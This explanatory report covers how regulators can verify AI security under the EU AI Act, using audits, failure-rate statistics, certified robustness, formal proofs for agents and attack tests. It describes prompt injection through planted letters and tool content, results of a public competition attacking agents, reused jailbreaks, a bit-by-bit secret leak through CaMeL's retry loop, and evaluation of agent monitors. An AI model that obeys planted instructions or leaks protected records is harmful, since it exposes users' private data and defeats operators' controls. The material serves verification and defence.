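# How regulators can verify AI security: tests, audits and compliance records

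## What AI security rules require and what verification means

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the organisations that build them, against people who deliberately attack or misuse them. An attacker may steal a model or write inputs that make a system do what its operator forbids. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges many developers to guard against such attacks, and governments and standards bodies elsewhere have issued their own rules. A security requirement is a rule in a law, standard or contract about how a system or its developer must withstand deliberate attack. It is of little use without verification, which means finding out whether the developer has met the requirement and whether the protections work. Verification falls largely to officials who did not build the system and often cannot see inside it.

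### One assistant, three things to verify

A benefits agency might put an enquiry assistant on its website. A claimant logs in and asks whether the agency has received her appeal, and the assistant looks up her file in the case database and answers. The agency rents the assistant's language model from a developer and adds written instructions, a filter that screens incoming messages, and the database connection. The deployed system is the whole product in use, including its model, filters, tools, data connections and settings.

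To judge whether this arrangement is secure, a regulator has to examine the developer's own security, the effectiveness of the mitigations, and the robustness of the deployed system. Good results on one are weak evidence about the others.

The developer's own security covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the computers that hold them, and the staff who can reach them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training a model on relatively few additional examples removed its safeguards and left its capabilities intact. The benefits agency cannot check any of the developer's security from its side of the contract.

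A mitigation, such as the agency's message filter, is a measure meant to prevent or limit an attack or misuse. Its efficacy is how far it reduces successful attacks under stated conditions. Those conditions start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One attacker might be a claimant with a valid login who types trick questions to see a neighbour's file. Another might post the agency a letter containing instructions addressed to the assistant, and wait for a clerk to scan it into the case file. A filter that checks only typed messages could stop nearly all of the trick questions but would miss the instructions in the letter. An attack test, in which people or programs try to make the system fail as a real attacker would, measures efficacy only for the attackers it imitates.

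Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change, including when an attacker changes them. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious messages sent to an AI assistant, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can send 200. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87 per cent. Whether that matters depends on the permissions of the assistant's database account, which are set outside the filter and the model. An attacker who gets past the filter can read other people's files if the account can open every file, but not if it can open only the file of the person logged in.

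### From requirement to judgement

Verification starts with a requirement. The developer claims to meet it and supports the claim with evidence, and an outsider judges whether the evidence is good enough. Verification can fail at any of these steps.

Verification can fail because the requirement itself is vague. Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Two competent engineers could disagree widely about what is "appropriate" for the benefits assistant. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. Standards such as ETSI EN 304 223, a European baseline for AI cybersecurity, are meant to be more specific.

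The next link is the robustness claim, which needs to name a system version, the conditions and the standard of success to be usable. For example, a developer might claim that version 3.2 of the assistant, with the filter on, never showed a claimant another person's file in 500 test sessions of up to 50 messages each. This claim could be true and still not meet the requirement, because it doesn't cover the scanned letters. It would also be out of date if the developer replaced the underlying model a month later, because it would describe the old system.

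Evidence usually reaches an official as a compliance record, a document or data file in a fixed format that an outsider can review. A common fault is that the record shows a test was done but not whether the system did well. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's obligations into eleven requirements and lists methods for checking each. It separates controls, such as documentation and management procedures, from tests, which measure how a system behaves, and assigns each method to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The only method it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming (another name for attack tests), and the assessor examines whether the provider conducts it. Read literally, this would pass a provider that ran red teaming even if its assistant leaked files in every session.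 Buscemi and colleagues do class red teaming as a test, and they call their mapping neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so they may well expect assessors to read the results. But *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has the same fault, since one of its yes/no checks is that robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded".

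If the recorded results show one leak in 500 sessions, someone must decide whether that is acceptable for a benefits database. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would give officials something to compare the figure with. The assessments themselves also need checking. Gekker and colleagues list three questions that still need research: whether assessment protocols find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach consistent results, and whether organisations that score well later have fewer incidents. Without an answer to the third, assessors could reach consistent results that are all wrong.

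### The European duties and their dates

The AI Act treats the objects of verification unevenly. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, so it comes closest to a duty of robustness for the deployed system. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, can be high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment. For the benefits assistant, classification depends largely on intended purpose. If it only answers enquiries, Article 15 probably does not apply, though data protection law still does. If the agency uses it to evaluate who qualifies for a benefit, Article 15 applies.

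The Act uses "robustness" differently from engineers. In Article 15, it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The Act's "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. "Where appropriate", the provider must take measures against attacks on training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, and breaches of confidentiality. Article 15 requires declared metrics only for accuracy. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but prescribes no unit.

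Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the main rule on developers' own security. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers of other general-purpose models have no equivalent duty.

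The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, addresses the efficacy of mitigations most plainly. It bans systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under its recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. A provider can hardly show this with a record that testing took place unless the record includes the results.

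| Duty | Main object | Assessment before sale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, sensitive uses in Annex III | Deployed system | By the provider itself, except for some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products | Deployed system | By the procedure in the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | Developer's own security | None | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
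| Ban on AI-made intimate and abuse imagery | Efficacy of safeguards | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed both Article 15 dates; the original date for sensitive uses was 2 August 2026. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament and Council explained that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They therefore postponed the duty partly because the means of checking compliance did not exist.

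For some systems, the postponement also lasts longer than the dates suggest. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type of system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final compliance date of 2 August 2030. Developers often update products built on language models, so a regulator may have to decide whether an update was a significant change before it can check compliance with Article 15.

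Complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy part of Article 15. That law sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU, and under its 2024 text most of them apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that falls under the law and meets its conditions is presumed to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, a rule the Omnibus also wrote into the AI Act. The presumption applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers those requirements. It can include protection against attacks, which Article 15 treats as cybersecurity, but not accuracy or robustness in the AI Act's narrower sense. A regulator would have to check whether the declaration covers poisoned training data and manipulated inputs or only ordinary software flaws. An assistant that an agency runs for itself on its own website would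 probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Who assesses and who can compel

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. The Act has two routes for high-risk AI systems. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and declares conformity. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, reviews both. The notified body can demand further tests, must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, and can get access to the trained model as a last resort.

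Most sensitive uses of AI do not require assessment by a notified body. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require it, and their providers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards. These are European standards cited in the Official Journal, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A bank's credit-scoring system goes through internal control, so the same company claims that the system resists attacks, supplies the evidence and makes the first judgement. No outsider examines that claim unless a national market surveillance authority decides to.

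AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. Where that law lets manufacturers self-assess on the basis of harmonised standards, the European Parliament and Council still allow it, provided the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They also instructed the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where equivalent product rules can limit particular duties under the Act. The duties the Commission may limit include those in Article 15.

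General-purpose models undergo no assessment before sale, but the Commission has had direct powers over them since 2 August 2026. It can request documentation from the developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through a programming interface or to source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance, but a code, unlike a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of conformity.

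The Omnibus extends the Commission's supervision from models to some of the systems built on them. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems built by the model's own developer or a company in the same group, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Where such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment, which notified bodies carry out at the provider's expense. Who supervises the benefits agency's assistant therefore depends on what the agency buys. If it buys a finished assistant from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the agency's use of the assistant. If the agency builds the assistant itself on a rented model, the national authority supervises the assistant and the Commission supervises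 the model. An attack that exploits both the model and the database connection then falls under both authorities.

### The gap as practitioners describe it

To use these powers, regulators need someone who knows how to check AI security. *AI Security Priorities*, which the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and several other organisations produced in July 2026, is an attempt to rank what the field lacks. Gekker and colleagues first sent 30 invitations for scoping interviews and held five. They then held a workshop where 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) rated the importance of candidate projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and researchers counted the existing public efforts.

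The ranking depends heavily on how the team converted ratings to points. A 5 became 100, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became 0, and a 1 became minus 10. "Develop assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies and AI systems" averaged 36.83 points, which ranked it eighth by raw score and seventh after the team merged related items on information sharing. The leading project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, averaged 46.89.

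Seventh place is a fragile result. At most 14 people scored the project, and if one expert had changed a 5 to a 4, the average would have fallen enough to drop it out of the top ten. Its cost-effectiveness ranking is more stable. Audit protocols scored 1.74, second of all the projects reported, and would still be second after the same changed vote. The team calculated this score by dividing average importance by the product of average effort and one plus the number of existing efforts. The team acknowledges that it could count only public work, so unpublished private assessments make a field look emptier than it is.

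AI security frameworks have multiplied, but there are no agreed audit procedures that regulators could use to evaluate compliance or companies could use to demonstrate it. Some attacks, such as poisoning the training data or copying a model's abilities by querying it many times, do not fit existing audit procedures, and many others lack reliable test tools. The field has not agreed on what to test. Procedures designed for today's systems may be out of date when the next ones arrive. If protocols do not test real security outcomes, companies will learn to satisfy the checklist without necessarily improving security.

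Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its recommendations, including audit protocols, could expand the market for those services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two authors co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND put the paper through independent peer review and gave the reviewers the full disclosure.

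The finding that regulators lack agreed procedures is well supported and does not rest on Irregular alone. Buscemi and colleagues, who work at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, describe the same gap between the Act's requirements and the activities that would verify them, and European legislators moved their own deadlines for a related reason. The commercial interest bears more on the proposed remedy, because some of its authors stand to gain if regulators choose expert audits and elite red-teaming over cheaper checks on more systems.

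## What statistics and formal proofs can show about robustness

The simplest evidence that a system is robust is a series of tests in which it never failed. Elementary probability shows how strong that evidence is if the system's inputs are random, but the evidence is much weaker if an attacker chooses them. A formal proof can also cover inputs chosen by an attacker, but only for a property that is stated exactly.

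### How many clean tests support a bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs enough tests that a system with that rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. So (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

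n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 100 |

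At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million queries a day would fail 100 times a day. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3 million tests without a failure, equal to about 43 minutes of the service's traffic, and a person or program has to judge every answer correctly. To expect less than one failure a day, the operator needs a rate below one in 100 million. Showing that takes about 300 million tests without a failure, or three days of traffic.

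Solved for p, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run. If the benefits assistant leaked nothing in 500 test sessions, its true leak rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 1 in 167. The limit is much higher for small samples. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, an evaluator raised no false signal on any of 20 components, but its false-signal rate could still have been as high as 13.9 per cent.

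A tester needs fewer tests if they accept less confidence or a higher failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to rule out a 5 per cent failure rate at 90 per cent confidence. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence from 2,995 to roughly 4,700.

Most public test sets are too small to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight, the largest with 2,100 items. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check this calculation.

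Showing that a mitigation works takes still more tests, because the tester has to compare two failure rates. Suppose a filter cuts failures from 1 per cent to half a per cent. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts with the filter and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

### What counts as a test

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of failure and that one result carries no information about the next. AI test sets often break the second assumption because they contain many rephrasings of a few templates. If a system resists one version, it will probably resist the others.

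Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 2,995 prompts then provides about as much evidence as 880 independent ones, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation does reduce the effective sample size.

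A developer's report can also leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the share of responses that failed, even though users receive individual responses. Similarly, a hundred messages from an expert who adjusts each one to the last answer count as one trial.

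The test inputs also have to resemble those the system will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) estimates failure rates from test cases drawn from a model of the system's operating conditions, and notes that existing test cases often follow a different distribution. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Prompts meant to imitate attackers would be expected to differ from ordinary queries, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a test that finds no failures on such prompts sets no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless someone can justify applying the result there.

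With a representative sample, statistics can put a limit on the chance of kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows such a failure. One method uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, since many one-off types suggest that others remain unseen. To check the bound against the true chance, the researchers simulated 1,000 evaluations, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a pool of 4,961 in which they knew every failure. A regulator would have to trust that future sessions resemble the pool.

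### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The developer's bound may be correct for random messages and still be no use against an attacker, who chooses which messages to send. Suppose that one message in a million makes the benefits assistant show another person's file. A claimant with ordinary questions will almost certainly never type it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day, and the assistant will fail each time.

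An attacker who cannot find such a message can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Against a filter that stops 999 messages in 1,000 (q = 0.1 per cent), an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The tester's formula also gives an attacker's chance of success. It takes 2,995 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and an attacker facing exactly that rate needs 2,995 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. To keep the chance of success below 5 per cent for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the developer has to get the failure rate per attempt under about 1 in 19,500. Showing that takes around 58,400 clean tests that resemble the attacker's attempts.

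Independence is a strong assumption here as well. It means that earlier attempts do not change the odds of later ones and no common cause makes attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 knows a trick that always works and the others know nothing useful. The average success rate is again 0.1 per cent, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 0.1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent predicted under independence. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. If the operator blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, the chance of success per account falls to about 1 per cent, but the attacker can raise the overall chance by opening more accounts. The value of q has to come from attack tests.

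A good attack test can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. If an attack campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (90 per cent) as against an unsafe one (10 per cent). Kaur calculates that a tester trying to distinguish failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence. But if the campaign also breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A regulator therefore needs to know how the same campaign performs against a model with a known weakness and against one that is acceptably safe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known weaknesses but almost never report how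 the campaign performs against them.

### Certified robustness for images

Certification gives a stronger guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size, including the worst one an attacker could choose, can alter the system's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for randomized smoothing, which was then the only certification method that worked on full-size photographs.

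The method turns an ordinary image classifier into a more stable one by adding noise. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the classifier on each copy. The class with the most votes is the answer. With two classes, if the winner's share of the votes under such noise is at least p, no change to the original image smaller than

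R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0, which is within that radius, could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

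To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that give the winner a share p. That classifier has a flat boundary between the classes. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same share is at least as hard to fool.

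The operator still has to estimate p by sampling, but random sampling is valid here because the defender adds the noise. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of a wrong certificate. As with other clean tests, even if all 100,000 copies agree, the operator can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

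On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified for 49 per cent of test images at radius 0.5, and for 12 per cent at radius 3.0. The heavier noise needed for the larger radius also cut ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent.

A proof about a network's equations may also fail for the software that runs it. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on such details of the machine they run on. Every verification tool the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks. A regulator who receives a certificate has to ask whether it covers the software as deployed, including its hardware and settings.

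### From pixels to language

Someone who wants to manipulate the benefits assistant can write a new letter instead of slightly altering an existing one. The distance between pixel values measures how much an image has changed, but there is no comparably useful measure for the meaning of a letter, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction and rewording it completely can leave its meaning intact.

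Researchers have certified text classifiers against every substitution from a list of synonyms. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, point out that such certificates don't cover attacks that leave the item itself unchanged. A genuine photograph from a different event, or a real quotation without its qualifying sentence, can mislead a system. These attacks change the relation between the item and its context, which current certification tools don't take as an input.

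Work on language models has extended smoothing to longer prompts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the fixed part of a prompt, randomly deletes pieces of the changeable part, and combines the model's responses to many such versions. The certificate covers any changes an attacker makes, up to a set number of pieces. In experiments on Llama-3, the success rate of attacks that use the model's gradients (measures of how sensitive it is to each input) fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the system kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent was measured against particular attacks, and the proof covers only prompts within the certified number of changes, which an attacker can exceed by writing a new prompt.

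### Proofs about agents

The content of a message often doesn't show whether an agent, a system that uses tools to act, is behaving securely. Opening a file is legitimate if the user asked for it, but a violation if the instruction came from a stranger's letter. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines four properties that depend on context: the agent pursues an authorised objective, each action serves that objective, commands come from authenticated sources, and information stays within its access limits. Some of these are much easier to define exactly than others. A database can record who may read a file, but deciding whether an action "serves" an objective takes judgement.

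The most credible guarantees come from restricting what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees. It recommends designing the surrounding software so that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for the program that calls the model and runs its tools. Every value in the system has a label that records whether it is secret and whether it comes from an untrusted source, and every calculation passes the labels on. A tool that sends money can refuse instructions with an untrusted label. Roughly, the theorem is that restricted data cannot influence unrestricted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes.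 It holds for every program in the paper's language, including code that the model writes, and a version of it holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof for the same code that runs the agent.

In tests of an agent on simulated banking tasks with three language models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tasks like this require the agent to trust some outside data, so the system lets it "endorse" such data in advance, which weakens the guarantee. Without endorsement, the labels blocked the attack, but the agent completed only 30 of 48 ordinary tasks with one model, down from 36, and 26 with another, down from 31.

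The test results alone would be much weaker evidence than the theorem. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never include, so these combinations barely tested the labels. On the 47 harder combinations, two of the three models resisted every attack. Garby and colleagues calculate that even this result is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4 per cent.

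They also show why a regulator should ask which parts of a system a guarantee covers. CaMeL, an earlier defence, tracks the flow of information inside its interpreter, the component that runs the agent's code. Nothing tracks the information that passes through the ordinary loop outside the interpreter, which restarts failed attempts. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract the rest bit by bit. CaMeL has no comparable proof, but a proof about its interpreter alone would not have covered this leak. Kekatos and colleagues found the same limitation across the 121 works they surveyed. Guarantees applied to single components, and no framework combined them into a guarantee for the whole system.

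### Which duties a proof can discharge

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, separates specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Proofs belong to verification. For the benefits assistant, a provider might prove that a database query made during a claimant's session returns only records that claimant may see. An official could check the proof by machine, and also check its assumptions that the login is genuine and the access list is correct.

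A proof cannot establish who should be on the access list. A guardian may need to see a relative's file, and a rule that lets people see only their own records would lock her out. If the provider leaves guardians out of the rule, the proof will still be valid, but the assistant will deny them access they need. Kekatos and colleagues warn of the same problem when software translates ordinary language into logic, because the guarantee then applies to the formula rather than the original sentence.

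Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which is far from a mathematical definition. Someone has to decide which failures count, what the attacker can do, and how much residual risk is acceptable in a benefits database in return for its usefulness. A provider can then prove that its system meets some of these requirements and use tests to estimate how well it meets others, but it cannot use mathematics to determine whether the requirements themselves were appropriate.

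## What attack tests show about mitigations

A provider that cannot prove its system secure can still measure how often attacks on it succeed. The result depends heavily on who attacks and how. Some tests run a fixed list of malicious inputs against every system. Others use adaptive attacks, in which people or programs study the defence and change their approach whenever it stops them. A mitigation usually scores better on the fixed list, so a regulator who sees only that score will tend to overrate the mitigation.

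### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Suppose the company that supplies the benefits agency's message filter collects 1,000 known malicious messages and adjusts the filter until it blocks 990 of them. The 99 per cent score shows that the filter recognises those messages and probably others like them. But an attacker who wants a neighbour's file can keep rewriting a message until it gets through. If developers train later versions of the filter on the same 1,000 messages, the score can also rise from year to year without the filter getting better at blocking new attacks.

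Developers' own tests overstated how well defences worked in image recognition before the same problem arose with language models. In the late 2010s researchers published many defences against manipulated images, and each team generally chose and configured the attacks used to test its own defence. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one classified fewer attacked images correctly than their papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, and several of the defences were broken.

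Croce, Hein and other researchers then made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Within each category, every model faces the same limit on how far an attacker may change an image, so readers can compare the scores. AutoAttack uses a fixed set of methods but computes new images for each model, so it is much harder to prepare for than a fixed list of images. It can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. RobustBench therefore excludes some types of defence that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, and records a lower score if someone defeats a model with a custom attack.

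Language models are harder to rank this way, since text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes. Publishing a list of working attacks also helps attackers. Fixed lists remain common because they are easy to repeat. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote requests for help with crimes, reworded them to make a larger set, and had a language model grade the answers. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists the limits of these tests: they use only text, measure only whether the model complies, and give the attacker a single message.

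OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed and an adaptive attack test of GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model. The fixed test used prompts that attacker programs had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models therefore do badly on it, and the gap between them and Astra exaggerates the improvement. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program it had not used to produce training data. In the adaptive test, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its approach over several turns. If the attacker is allowed n attempts, Astra gets credit only if it resists all n. OpenAI ran both tests without the filters that protect the product, so they measure one mitigation, safety training, and not the deployed system.

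OpenAI has also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. A new test can produce a wider range of scores again. On its own set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on this set, but on a different set both figures could have been almost anything.

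Evaluators can make a similar mistake by choosing weak adaptive attackers. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy can produce misleading evaluations of monitors, which watch AI agents for misbehaviour.

### Two thousand attackers and 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models and could adapt their attacks as they went. Gray Swan, a company that develops AI security tests, ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants did not know which model they faced. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and in each one participants tried to make the agent do something its rules forbade, such as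 disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge scored the attempts immediately, government experts settled appeals, and the best attackers shared $171,800 in prizes.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or roughly 3.4 per cent. The average success rate was 12.7 per cent per user session, in which an attacker may send several messages. It was 100 per cent per target behaviour, because participants got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. All three figures describe the same month of attacks on the same models, so a developer could truthfully quote a far lower success rate than a critic.

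Attackers succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly, and in 27.1 per cent when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent respectively. If the benefits assistant behaves like these agents, an attack planted in a letter in the case file is much more likely to succeed than one typed by a claimant.

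Gray Swan and the institute then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most broke them on nearly all when given ten. The results show that an attacker can reuse someone else's attack, even on a model that the original attacker never saw. They don't measure how often an ordinary malicious message succeeds, because every one of these attacks had already worked at least once.

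A collection like this is also a fixed list that would lose its value once developers trained on it. Gray Swan planned to keep its ranking private and to refresh the attacks from later competitions, which makes the ranking the closest equivalent to RobustBench for agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held six further rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 with the British and American government institutes and the major developers. Those rounds used planted instructions meant to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them, which tests deployed systems better than a simulation does.

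The 2025 competition compared models with one another, so it doesn't show how much any one filter or training method adds. Participants also got immediate feedback on every attempt. A real attacker might not get that feedback, but might have more than a month.

### What a filter adds

To find out what a mitigation contributes, a tester has to attack the same model with and without it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this for a pair of filters that check what a user writes and what the model answers. The filters are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two tests of different versions of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

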